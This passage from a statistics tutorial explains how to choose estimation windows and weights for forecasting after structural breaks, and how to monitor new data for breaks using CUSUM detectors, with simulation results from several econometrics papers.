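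The expanding window, which keeps every observation, is the best choice if there is no break. After a break it adapts slowly, because the bias halves only once there are as many new observations as old ones. In the worked series, with its shift of 3, the expected forecast is 4 after four new observations and 4.5 after eight, and it is still 0.3 too low after 72.

To use a post-break window, the forecaster estimates the break date and fits the model to the observations after it. This works badly if the estimated date is far from the true one, or if few observations follow the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest that any window contain at least two to three times as many observations as the model has coefficients.

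The trade-off window applies their formula directly. The forecaster estimates the break date, then the coefficients and error variance on each side, and puts these estimates into the formula to find how many old observations to add. The formula also needs the size of the break, which can be hard to estimate precisely. In the example with a shift of 0.5, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.47. The best number of old observations to keep is two, but an estimate one standard error too high would lead the forecaster to keep none, and an estimate one standard error too low would lead the forecaster to keep all eight.

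Cross-validation avoids estimating the size of the break by trying out each window on recent data:

1. Set aside the last part of the sample as an evaluation period. Pesaran and Timmermann use the last quarter.
2. Pick a starting date, fit the model from that date up to the evaluation period, and forecast the next observation. Add that observation to the data, refit, forecast the one after it, and continue to the end of the sample.
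3. Average the squared errors.
4. Repeat for every allowed starting date, choose the one with the smallest average, and refit the model on all the data from that date to the present.

A forecaster who has estimated the break date can consider only estimation windows that start no later than the first observation after that date, since a later start would leave out useful post-break data.

Suppose the evaluation period in the worked series is the last three observations and every fit needs at least two observations. The average squared error is 8.3 for a window starting at observation 1 and falls to 3.5 for one starting at observation 8. The window cannot start at observation 9, because the first fit would have only one observation. The chosen window therefore includes one value from before the break, and the forecast is 5.4 instead of 6.

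Cross-validation has this problem whenever the break is recent. With 100 observations, an evaluation period of 25 and a minimum of 10 for each fit, the window cannot start much after observation 65. The length of the evaluation period is also a compromise, because a short one makes the ranking of the windows noisy and a long one favours windows that worked well in the past.

### Averaging forecasts over windows

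The forecaster can fit the model to many windows that all end at the latest observation and average the forecasts, instead of choosing one window. The simplest version gives every forecast the same weight and requires the forecaster to choose only a minimum window length. Another version weights each forecast by the inverse of its average squared error in the evaluation period. Either version can use an estimated break date to exclude the shortest windows.

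In the example with a shift of 0.5, averaging over windows of 2 to 12 observations gives an added error of 0.110, which is lower than the 0.128 of the best single window and does not require knowing the break date. With a shift of 3, averaging gives an added error of 1.22, far above the 0.150 of the post-break window, because most of the windows contain data from before the break.

Pesaran and Pick proved in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* that if the mean has shifted once, averaging forecasts across estimation windows always gives a smaller bias than using all the data. The variance is usually higher, so the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) may be higher when the shift is very small. With 100 observations, a minimum window of five and a shift of one standard deviation ten observations ago, averaging lowers the MSFE by 0.31σ². Without a shift, it raises the MSFE by only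 0.008σ².

They also compared averaging with post-break windows in 10,000 simulated samples of 100 observations. When the forecaster had to estimate the break date, averaging gave a lower MSFE for shifts smaller than one standard deviation, and the post-break window did better at one standard deviation. When the date was known, the post-break window could do better even at 0.75 standard deviations. For weekly returns on 20 equity index futures, averaging had the lowest typical forecast error among several methods, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

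### Which window did best in simulations

Pesaran and Timmermann compared the methods in the same 5,000-sample simulations in which they estimated break dates, with 100 or 200 observations and a break at 25, 50 or 75 percent of the sample. The outcome depends on its own previous value and on one predictor. In the designs below, the predictor's coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 (small break) or 2 (large break), or the standard deviation of the errors rises from 1 to 4. The table gives each method's MSFE with 100 observations, divided by the MSFE from using the full sample, so a figure below 1 means the method forecast better than using all the data.

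| Break | Position | Post-break, date estimated | Trade-off, date estimated | Cross-validation, date estimated | Cross-validation, no date | Equal average, no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.017 | 1.017 | 1.006 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Small | 25% | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
| Small | 50% | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Small | 75% | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.828 | 0.791 |
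| Large | 25% | 0.719 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| Large | 50% | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.488 | 0.493 | 0.546 |
| Large | 75% | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| Variance only | 25% | 1.036 | 1.035 | 1.009 | 1.030 | 1.034 |
| Variance only | 50% | 1.104 | 1.096 | 1.017 | 1.033 | 1.039 |
| Variance only | 75% | 1.207 | 1.191 | 1.017 | 1.030 | 1.038 |

For large breaks, estimating the break date first improves the forecasts, especially when the break is late. With a large, late break, the post-break window has an MSFE of 0.400, compared with about 0.56 for cross-validation and averaging. This is close to the 0.369 obtained with the true date, although the estimated date was usually too early.

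For small breaks, averaging over windows without estimating the break date did better than every method that estimated it. That advantage depends on the sample being short. With 200 observations, the equal average and the post-break window performed about equally well when the small break came early (0.926 and 0.924), and the post-break window did better when it came late (0.704 compared with 0.764).

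When only the error variance rose, no method in the table beat using the full sample. The coefficients had not changed, so the old data were just as relevant as the new data and less noisy. For a late break, using only post-break data raised the MSFE by 17 percent even when the true break date was known. When the date was estimated, the increase was 21 percent, probably because the noisier data led to false detections of breaks in the coefficients.

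The trade-off window was usually slightly worse than the post-break window, because errors in the estimated coefficients outweighed the benefit of the formula. Weighting the forecasts by their inverse squared errors did badly when the forecaster used an estimated break date. With a large break 75 percent of the way through the sample, its relative MSFE was 0.767, because most of the windows it averaged started long before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann generally recommend estimating the date and then cross-validating, as the more robust approach, but their results do not support this for recent large breaks.

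They also simulated two breaks, after one third and two thirds of the sample. When the predictor's coefficient rose and then returned to its old value, the post-break window had a relative MSFE of 0.744. Inverse-error weighting had a relative MSFE of 1.049, which is worse than ignoring the breaks. When the coefficient rose twice, the relative MSFE was 0.223 for the post-break window and 0.324 for the equal average.

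All these designs keep the long-run mean of the series constant, so they leave out location shifts. The results may therefore understate how much including old data worsens forecasts after such a shift.

### Weighting old data instead of cutting it

A window gives every observation a weight of either zero or one. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, instead derived the weights that minimize the MSFE. For one break in the mean, with known date and size, the weights are constant within each regime. If n₁ is the number of old observations, each of them should get

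1/(1 + n₁d²/σ²)

times the weight of a new one. In the example with a shift of 0.5, this ratio is 0.23. Each old observation gets about 4 percent of the total weight and each new one about 17 percent, and the added error is 0.103. Boot and Pick's combined forecast uses the same weights, since averaging the full-sample and post-break forecasts also gives old observations a smaller, equal weight.

With two breaks, observations in the latest regime do not always get the largest weights. Suppose there are 100 observations, with breaks after the 30th and the 60th. The mean is 0.5σ below its current level in the first regime and 1.5σ above it in the second. The best weights are then about 1.4 percent for each observation in the first regime, 0.5 percent in the second and 1.1 percent in the third. The extra weight on the first regime offsets the bias from the second. This result depends on knowing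 both shifts precisely, so it is of little practical use when the forecaster has to estimate them.

#### Robust weights

Pesaran and colleagues also derived weights for a forecaster who does not know the date. In a long sample, the optimal weights for a given break are close to those of a post-break window: zero for old data and equal weights for new data. Averaging these weights over all possible dates, each equally likely, gives observation t a weight proportional to

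−ln(1 − t/n)

with the last observation getting the same weight as the one before it. The size of the break drops out, so the forecaster does not need to estimate it. The weights rise steadily towards the present. With twelve observations, the first gets 0.7 percent of the weight and the last 20 percent. An equal average of forecasts over all windows gives nearly the same weights, because recent observations appear in more windows and also count for more in the short ones.

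#### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing updates the previous forecast each period:

new forecast = γ × previous forecast + (1 − γ) × latest observation

The weight of an observation therefore shrinks by the factor γ each period. With γ = 0.95 it halves in about 14 periods, and with γ = 0.98 in about 34. These weights are optimal in a long sample if the mean follows a random walk, changing a little every period. The best γ is the one for which (1 − γ)/√γ equals the standard deviation of these changes divided by that of the errors. For example, γ = 0.95 is best when the mean typically moves by about 5 percent of an error standard deviation per period.

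The next table compares the added errors for eight observations before the break and four after it, with an error variance of 0.6. The post-break window assumes that the break date is known, and the optimal weights also assume that the size of the shift is known.

| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve observations | 0.050 | 0.161 | 4.050 |
| Post-break window | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
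| Average over windows of 2 to 12 | 0.078 | 0.110 | 1.221 |
| Robust weights | 0.081 | 0.110 | 1.112 |
| Exponential smoothing, γ = 0.8 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 1.282 |
| Exponential smoothing, γ = 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.235 |
| Optimal weights | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.148 |

Robust weights, averaging, and smoothing with γ = 0.8 protect well against a small break but poorly against a large one. Smoothing with γ = 0.5 handles the large break much better, but it is four times as noisy as using the full sample when there is no break.

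The forecaster can choose γ from the data. *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) describes a method by Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price that uses cross-validation to select the rate of down-weighting in models without predictors.

#### How the weights performed

Pesaran and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each design. The table shows the MSFE relative to full-sample estimation for 100 observations with a mean shift ten observations before the end.

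| Method | Shift of 0.5σ | Shift of 1σ | Shift of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, break known | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Optimal weights, break estimated | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Post-break window, date estimated | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Robust weights, any date | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Robust weights, break in last quarter | 0.901 | 0.705 | 0.480 |
| Average over windows | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 |
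| Exponential smoothing, γ = 0.95 | 0.916 | 0.759 | 0.579 |

The methods that estimate the break do worse than using the full sample for the smallest shift, and almost as well as possible for the largest. A forecaster who knows only that the break happened in the last quarter of the sample can spread the robust weights over those dates, which works better than estimating the date when the shift is 1σ.

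Robust weights also did well when the mean followed a random walk. With 50 observations and moderate drift, they gave a lower MSFE than exponential smoothing with an estimated γ, which is hard to estimate in a short sample. With 200 observations, exponential smoothing was better.

Pesaran and colleagues then used the term spread to predict GDP growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. For forecasts one quarter ahead, robust weights had a lower MSFE than equal weights in all nine countries, by 4 to 15 percent in eight of them and by 0.1 percent in Australia. Post-break windows based on estimated break dates had a higher MSFE than equal weights in six countries, including Spain, where it was 80 percent higher.

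The results behind these averages changed greatly over time. For US growth four quarters ahead, robust weights reduced the MSFE by 43 percent in 1994–2000 and raised it by 70 percent in 2001–2006. A forecaster who adopted them because of their record in the 1990s would have done much worse than one who kept weighting all the data equally.

### A rolling window for gradual change

If the coefficients drift, there is no break date at which to start the window. A rolling window then has to be short enough to follow the drift and long enough to average out the noise. Suppose the mean rises steadily by a total of c over n observations. The average of the last R observations lags behind the current mean by about cR/(2n), so the added error is

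c²R²/(4n²) + σ²/R

which is smallest at R = (2σ²/c²)^(1/3) × n^(2/3). If the total drift is 2σ, the best window is 17 observations when n is 100 and 27 when n is 200. Inoue and colleagues proved that the same rate, n^(2/3), holds for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly.

The rate applies when the total drift stays the same as n grows. If the series instead drifts at a constant speed, c grows in proportion to n and the best window stays at 17.

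In practice the forecaster doesn't know the speed of the drift. Inoue and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant, using Bai and Perron's test. If the test does not reject, use all the data.
2. If it rejects, choose a long pilot window by cross-validation. On that window, fit a regression that allows each coefficient to follow a straight line over time. The end of each line is an estimate of that coefficient today.
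3. Use these estimates to make a pilot forecast.
4. Make an ordinary rolling-window forecast for each candidate window length, and choose the length whose forecast is closest to the pilot forecast.

The pilot forecast has little bias, because it allows for the trend in the coefficients, but it is noisy. The final forecast uses the pilot only to choose the window. In their simulations, the shortest candidate was the larger of 20 and 1.5n^(2/3), and the longest was four to six times n^(2/3). With 100 observations the shortest was 32, so the search would have missed the best length of 17 in the example above. This would raise the MSFE only slightly, from 1.09σ² to 1.13σ².

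This method can use lagged values of y as predictors and can forecast several periods ahead. In 5,000 simulations per design, it performed well when the coefficients drifted, and about as well as methods designed for abrupt breaks when the coefficients jumped.

Inoue and colleagues applied the method to US data, forecasting from 1984 to 2014 and using a fixed window of 40 quarters as the benchmark. For output growth, the method often reduced the typical error (the square root of the MSFE) by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. For inflation, it hardly ever beat the fixed window at short horizons. This may be because, in their tests, the coefficients were unstable in the output regressions but mostly stable in the inflation regressions. The method also did worse during the recession of 2007–2009, when an outlier dominated the errors.

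### Windows for factor models and financial risk

Many economic forecasts use factors, a few series that summarize the common movements of a hundred or more variables. The forecaster must estimate the factors as well as the coefficients, and both can change over time. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the method of Inoue and colleagues to this case. For each candidate window, the forecaster re-extracts the factors from that window alone, refits the regression and compares the forecast with a pilot forecast. The pilot allows for trends in the coefficients and in the links between the factors and the individual variables.

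In 1,000 simulations with 100 variables and 100 periods, the new method's typical error after a large mid-sample break was 46 percent of the error from using the full sample. The earlier method, applied as if the estimated factors were ordinary data, had an error of 55 percent. For smooth changes, the new method's error was 57 percent and the earlier method's was 69 percent. Without any change, the new method was 2 percent worse than using the full sample. The simulated changes were very large, with the factor's coefficient tripling, so the gains in real data may be much smaller. Djogbenou does not test the method on real data.

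Banks need forecasts of extreme losses as well as of averages. Value-at-Risk at the 95 percent level is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5 percent of days. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, choose the longest window that does not fit recent data significantly worse than shorter windows do. To check a window of k observations, they compare it with every shorter candidate:

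1. Estimate the forecast on the last k observations and on the last i, where i is smaller than k.
2. Calculate how much worse the longer window's forecast fits the last i observations.
3. Resample those i observations with replacement many times and re-estimate the forecast each time. This shows how much worse the fit could be by chance.
4. Reject the longer window if the gap exceeds the 90th percentile of the resampled gaps.

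For a mean, the gap is the squared difference between the two averages. In the worked series, the last five observations average 5.4 and the last four average 6, so the gap is 0.36. Resampling the last four observations gives a 90th percentile of 0.25, so the method rejects the window of five. It also rejects all longer windows, so it keeps the four observations after the break.

In simulations of 2,000 days with a single jump in the mean, the method's mean squared error for Value-at-Risk was 0.019, compared with 0.028 for a fixed 250-day window and 0.125 for all the data. It had no clear advantage when the mean followed a random walk. Li and colleagues also forecast Value-at-Risk together with expected shortfall, the average loss beyond it, for the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2025. The method's average score was about 4 percent better than the 250-day window's, but a 750-day window was slightly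 better during the tariff turmoil of 2025.

### What changes in autoregressive models

Pesaran and Timmermann's theory assumes that the predictors are unrelated to all past and future errors. Under that assumption, adding more data from before the break never reduces the squared bias. Lagged values of y violate the assumption because they contain past errors, and Pesaran and Timmermann note that the result need not hold in autoregressive models, which their 2005 paper covers.

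OLS underestimates the coefficient on a lagged value in short samples, even without a break. For a regression on one lag and an intercept, the average error is about −(1 + 3ρ)/n, where ρ is the true coefficient and n is the number of observations. If ρ is 0.7 and there are 25 observations after the break, the estimate averages about 0.58.

If ρ was 0.9 before the break, adding some old data raises the estimate towards 0.7, which can reduce both its bias and its variance. If ρ was 0.5, adding old data lowers the estimate further, and the two biases add up. A forecaster with an autoregressive model should therefore consider the direction of the change as well as its size, and keep more old data when the series has become less persistent.

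Cross-validation and averaging over windows still work in autoregressive models because they do not rely on the formula. The optimal and robust weights come from theory that assumes the model has no lagged outcomes, so a forecaster who uses them in an autoregressive model should first check them on past forecasts.

### Matching the method to the break

In the table below, a small break is one that moves the forecast by less than about one error standard deviation. Pesaran and Pick found the crossover near this size with 100 observations. The crossover is lower in longer samples, where the break date is easier to estimate.

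| Size of break | Observations since the break | Date | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break found, and the test had good power | – | – | Expanding window |
| Small | Any number | Known | Average of the full-sample and post-break forecasts |
| Small | Any number | Uncertain | Robust weights or an equal average over windows |
| Large | At least three per coefficient | Known or precisely estimated | Post-break window |
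| Large | Fewer than three per coefficient | Known | Optimal weights, which keep a little old data |
| Large | Half the sample or more | Uncertain | Cross-validated window |
| Large | A quarter of the sample or less | Uncertain | Robust weights spread over the plausible dates |
| Gradual drift | – | No single date | Rolling window chosen by Inoue and colleagues' method, or exponential smoothing for a mean |
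| Error variance only | Any number | Any | Expanding window for the forecast, recent errors for its interval |

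## Monitoring new data and re-estimating the model

An estimation window chosen today may no longer suit the data after the next break, so a forecaster who receives new data every month needs a way to keep checking the model and a plan for when a check fails.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

The CUSUM and sup-Wald tests are meant to be run once on a fixed sample, with a 5 percent chance of finding a break that isn't there. If the forecaster repeats the test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing, though the overlap between monthly samples makes it grow more slowly than it would with independent tests.

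Suppose a series has a known mean of 3 and a known error variance. After each new observation, a forecaster tests whether the average of all the new observations so far differs from 3, using the usual limits of ±1.96 standard errors. If the mean never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5 percent after one observation, 19 percent after ten, 37 percent after a hundred and 53 percent after a thousand.

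Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) show in *Monitoring Structural Change* that repeating a one-off test as new data arrive will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The sum of n uncorrelated errors has a standard deviation of σ√n, but its largest swings grow slightly faster, in proportion to √(n ln ln n), so the sum eventually crosses a boundary proportional to √n even when there is no break.

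Demetrescu, Schmidt and Taylor (2026) write in *Real-Time Monitoring for Stock Return Predictability in Nonstationary Volatility Environments* that detecting short spells of predictable stock returns typically means reapplying a one-off test statistic as new data arrive.

### How sequential monitoring works

Chu and his coauthors fix the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Their CUSUM procedure has four steps:

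1. Choose a historical period of T observations in which the relationship was stable.
2. Estimate the error standard deviation σ̂ from that period.
3. For each new observation, compute the recursive residual and add it to a running sum that starts at zero when monitoring begins. The sum divided by σ̂√T is the detector.
4. Raise an alarm the first time the detector, in absolute value, crosses a boundary that widens over time.

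After observation t, with r = t/T, the boundary is

√(r × [ln r + 2 ln(1/α)])

where α is the total false-alarm rate. At 5 percent, 2 ln(1/α) is 5.99.

A short argument shows why this works. In long samples, the detector of a stable relationship behaves like Brownian motion. Call its value W and consider the quantity

M = exp(W²/(2r)) / √r

M equals 1 when monitoring starts and is never negative. As long as the relationship is stable, M's expected future value equals its current value. The chance that M ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 percent, because otherwise its expected value would be above 1. Solving M = 20 for W gives the boundary, and the 5 percent limit holds however long monitoring lasts.

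Suppose the first eight observations in the worked series are the historical period. Their average is 3 and σ̂ is √(4/7) = 0.756, so the scaling factor is 0.756 × √8 = 2.14.

| t | Running sum | Detector | 5% boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 5.47 | 2.56 | 2.79 |
| 11 | 7.76 | 3.63 | 2.95 |
| 12 | 9.85 | 4.61 | 3.10 |

The alarm comes at observation 11, the third from the new regime. Eight observations are too few for the large-sample theory to apply, so the example only shows how to do the arithmetic.

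Monitoring is reliable only if the historical period is stable. If that period contains a break, the coefficients mix two regimes and σ̂ is too large, so later breaks are harder to detect. The forecaster should therefore run a one-off test on the historical period before monitoring starts.

### Choosing the monitoring horizon

The forecaster also has to decide how long to monitor. Chu's boundary is designed for monitoring with no end date. If the end date is fixed, a lower boundary is enough, because there are fewer chances for a false alarm.

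*Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change* gives critical values in both cases for Otto and Breitung's stacked backward CUSUM detector. At each new date, the detector adds up the latest j residuals, for every j from one to the number of observations since monitoring began. It divides each sum by σ̂√T and by the boundary function 1 + 2j/T, and keeps the largest ratio. Like the backward CUSUM test, it can therefore leave out the residuals from before the break.

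Suppose a forecaster has ten years of quarterly history and a regression on a constant. The 5 percent critical value is then 0.859 for two years of monitoring, 1.202 for ten years and 1.462 for ninety years. Planning to monitor for ninety years instead of two raises the boundary by 70 percent.

When a short horizon ends, however, the forecaster has to start again with a new historical period and another 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Over ten separate two-year periods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40 percent. A fixed horizon suits a forecaster with a planned end date, such as the next full review of the model. Otherwise an open-ended boundary is safer.

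In the worked series, the stacked detector alarms at observation 10, one observation earlier than Chu's. The last two residuals give 2.56/1.5 = 1.71, above the critical value of 1.202 for monitoring up to observation 16. The earlier alarm is due to the lower boundary, since the break comes at the start of monitoring and there are no earlier residuals to leave out.

### Detection delay

The detection delay is the number of observations between the break and the alarm. Simulations by Chu and colleagues show that it depends on the size of the change, the amount of noise and the position of the break.

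Otto and Breitung compared open-ended detectors with a historical period of 200 observations, a mean shift of 0.8σ and monitoring up to observation 4,000. The forward CUSUM in the table sums all residuals since monitoring began, as Chu's detector does, but uses the straight-line boundary of the 1975 test. The table shows average delays in observations.

| Observations between start of monitoring and break | Stacked backward CUSUM | Forward CUSUM, straight line | Chu's detector |
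|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 46 | 70 |
| 200 | 34 | 70 | 80 |
| 600 | 57 | 162 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 255 | 137 |

The stacked detector is the fastest throughout. Its advantage over the forward CUSUM grows as the break comes later, because the forward sum has collected more noise by then. Part of the stacked detector's advantage over Chu's detector comes from its higher false-alarm rate, 3.8 percent compared with 2.2 percent.

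Even the fastest detector is slow for forecasting. A delay of 28 observations is seven years of quarterly data. With 40 quarters of history, 40 quarters of monitoring and a break ten quarters into monitoring, the average path of the stacked detector reaches its boundary about 5 quarters after the break if the shift is 2σ and 16 quarters after it if the shift is 1σ. If the shift is 0.8σ, the path doesn't reach the boundary before monitoring ends. Noise can make the actual alarm earlier or later.

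#### Monitoring COVID-19 infections

Daily data shorten the delay in calendar time. Otto and Breitung monitored daily new COVID-19 infections in the United States for the second and third waves, which started in June and September 2020. Their two six-week historical periods, April 10 to May 21 and July 20 to August 30, each began after a peak in infections.

Infection counts follow a weekly pattern, so they used the change from the same day a week earlier. They regressed this change on its own values two and seven days before and tested for a rise in the intercept at the 5 percent level, with no end date for the monitoring. They also ran a version without lags that corrects the variance for autocorrelation.

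Both the stacked detector and the older forward CUSUM raised alarms at the end of June and at the end of September, but the stacked detector did so 2 to 16 days earlier. This is a useful gain during an epidemic, but the evidence comes from only two waves, and Otto and Breitung chose the historical periods knowing when the waves had come. A forecaster in May 2020 would have had to judge whether the first wave was really over.

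#### Watching several series at once

A break that affects many series may show up sooner if the forecaster monitors them together. In *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, Groen, Kapetanios and Price (2009) remove the correlation between the series, compute a CUSUM detector for each, and track the largest. The boundary has to be higher than for a single series to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5 percent. With 80 series, each can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.064 percent, which raises Chu's boundary at the start of monitoring from 2.45 to 3.83. In their simulations, the joint detector was still faster and more likely to find the break, as long as enough of the series changed at about the same time.

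They applied it to about 80 components of the UK retail prices index from 2001. It signalled a break in 2005 that monitoring the overall index would have missed. They describe the evidence for a break in the overall index as not overwhelming, and they found no evidence of one in the version that excludes mortgage interest payments, which was the official inflation target for much of the period.

### Forecasting when few new observations exist

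After an alarm, the forecaster has to estimate when the break happened and decide how to forecast with the data that have arrived since. Only dates after the start of monitoring are candidates for the break. In the worked series, the stacked detector alarms at observation 10. Otto and Breitung's estimator gives 3.58 for the last residual alone and 3.87 for the last two, so it correctly places the start of the new regime at observation 9.

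The rule of two to three observations per coefficient requires four to six post-break observations for a regression on a constant and one lag. With a constant and four lags, it requires 10 to 15, or up to almost four years of quarterly data. Small breaks take so long to detect that there are often enough observations by the time of the alarm. Post-break data are scarcest after large breaks, which trigger an alarm within a few observations and do the most damage to forecasts.

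#### Intercept corrections

The forecaster can keep the old model and add its latest error to the next forecast instead of re-estimating everything. Econometricians call this an intercept correction, and Clements and Hendry studied it. In the earlier example of a location shift, where the long-run mean rises from 3 to 6, the old model's one-period forecasts are 1.5 too low. With an error variance of 0.6, their MSFE is 1.5² + 0.6 = 2.85.

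The latest error contains the same bias of 1.5 plus that period's noise. Adding it to the forecast removes the bias but doubles the variance, so the MSFE is 1.2. Adding the average of the last four errors instead lowers the MSFE to 0.75, once four errors from the new regime are available. In general, correcting by the average of k errors helps if the squared bias is larger than σ²/k.

#### Differenced forecasts

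Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, note that Hendry has also often suggested forecasts that ignore the old level of the series. The simplest is the random-walk forecast, which sets the next value equal to the latest one. For a trending series such as GDP, the double-differenced forecast sets the next period's growth equal to the latest growth.

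A forecaster can also difference the model itself. If yₜ = c + ρyₜ₋₁ + eₜ, subtracting the equation for one period from the equation for the next removes c, and the forecast becomes

yₜ + ρ(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

This equals the old model's forecast plus its latest error, so it is an intercept correction in another form. Since c has dropped out, it no longer matters whether c has changed.

These forecasts adapt within one or two periods but are noisy when nothing has changed. In the worked series, the random-walk forecast has an average squared error of 1.67 for observations 10 to 12, compared with 8.26 for the mean of all earlier observations. For observations 2 to 8, before the break, the random-walk forecast has the larger error, 1.57 compared with 0.92. These forecasts are therefore best used for a limited time after an alarm, until there are enough new data to return to an estimated model.

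### Monitoring compared with methods that need no detection

Averaging forecasts over windows, rolling windows and exponential weights all adapt to a break without detecting it. Eklund and colleagues compared them with a strategy based on monitoring:

1. Forecast with the full sample until the monitoring test raises an alarm, and treat the alarm date as the break date.
2. Wait five observations, then estimate a second model on the data since the alarm.
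3. Combine the two forecasts, raising the weight on the second model steadily from 0 to 1 over the next f observations, with f equal to 20 or 60.
4. After that, use only the second model.

They simulated 500 samples per design, with a break at observation 110 and forecasts from observation 100 to 150. The table shows designs in which the intercept starts at −1.2 and rises by different amounts. Each figure is a method's typical error divided by the typical error from using the full sample.

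| Method | No change | Rise of 0.4 | Rise of 1.2 | Rise of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, f = 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Monitoring, f = 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Average over windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Exponential weights, 5% decay | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
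| Exponential weights, average of 10, 20 and 30% decay | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Monitoring never did worse than the full sample, but for large breaks its gains were much smaller than those of the other methods. The design explains some of this. With f = 60, even if the alarm came on the day of the break, the new model would have a weight of only 35/61, or 57 percent, at the end of the evaluation period. Treating the alarm date as the break date also discards all post-break observations that arrived before the alarm. A forecaster who dated the break and moved to the new data faster would do better after a large break but would make larger errors after a false alarm.

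Eklund and colleagues then forecast 94 UK and 97 US quarterly series, each from its own previous value. This table again gives typical errors as a ratio to the full-sample error, averaged across the series.

| Forecast period | Monitoring, f = 40 | Rolling window of 40 | Average over windows | Exponential weights, 5% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1992–1999 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
| UK 2000–2008 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.914 |
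| US 1975–1986 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.043 |
| US 1986–1997 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| US 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 | 0.984 |

Averaging over windows was best or tied for best among these methods in every period except 1975–1986, when no method beat the full sample. The gains were larger in the UK, where a one-off test on all the data found breaks in 33 of the 94 series, compared with six series in the US.

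Eklund and colleagues call monitoring a conservative strategy because it rarely leads to large errors. For the UK series, its error was at most 5 percent larger than the error from using the full sample, compared with 30 percent for averaging. The US data support this less well, since in 1998–2008 the error was up to 62 percent larger for monitoring and 11 percent larger for averaging.

#### Breaks that keep recurring

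Monitoring for a single break makes little sense if the mean shifts repeatedly. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, an earlier version of the paper, derive the MSFE when the mean shifts with probability p each period, by a random amount with variance s². In a long sample of n observations, the breaks add about

nps²/3

to the MSFE of the full-sample mean. A rolling window of m observations replaces n with m. Averaging over all windows lowers the factor from 1/3 to 7/54, which removes 61 percent of the damage. But the damage still grows with n, whereas with exponential weights it stays bounded. A forecaster who expects frequent shifts should therefore prefer exponential weights or a short rolling window.

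### Data that are later revised

Eklund and colleagues used the final versions of their series. A forecaster working in real time sees first releases, which statistical agencies later revise, so the latest observations, which matter most, are also the least reliable.

Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, simulated revised data with a break at the end of the sample and forecast the next ten periods. The full sample gave the most accurate forecasts in 52 of 108 combinations of break, sample size and type of forecast when the revisions added new information, and in 55 of 108 when they corrected measurement errors. The full sample did poorly mainly when the coefficient on the lagged value changed a lot. When the forecasts covered twenty periods, averaging over windows and exponential weights with 5 percent decay beat it in most cases.

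Hännikäinen also forecast US inflation for ten quarters from 1982, just after a sharp fall. The other methods' typical errors were 7.5 to 52.9 percent larger than the full sample's. A likely reason is that a 20-quarter window in 1982 mostly covered the high inflation of the late 1970s, while the full sample went back to 1965 and included years with inflation closer to its new level. The differences were smaller for GDP growth after the 2008 crisis. These results cannot support a general rule, because there were only ten forecasts from each episode and Hännikäinen chose the episodes afterwards by looking at plots of the series.

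Two changes to the model improved forecasts more consistently. Hännikäinen found that estimating the model only on first releases, the type of data that goes into the forecast, lowered the typical error by 4.2 to 13.8 percent compared with estimating it on the latest revised data. Modelling the change in inflation instead of its level lowered the typical error over the full sample by 7 to 19 percent, as one would expect if differenced forecasts adapt faster after a shift in the mean.

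### Re-estimating on a schedule or after an alarm

Most forecasters re-estimate on a schedule, for example every quarter. With an expanding window, the schedule hardly matters. If the mean shifts after forty observations and five more arrive, re-estimating it closes only 5/45, or 11 percent, of the gap to its new level. Re-estimating after an alarm therefore helps little unless the forecaster also changes the window, the weights or the intercept.

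Frequent re-estimation matters much more with a short rolling window or exponential weights, because each new observation has a large weight. A forecaster using these methods should re-estimate every period. This takes almost no computation and does not depend on a monitoring alarm, which may come years after a break.

Re-estimating the model should not include choosing new predictors with one-off tests. Rossi and Inoue show in *Recursive Predictability Tests for Real-Time Data* that repeating such tests at each re-estimation distorts their size, selects models with too many predictors, and may make the forecasts worse. They propose a sequential test instead.

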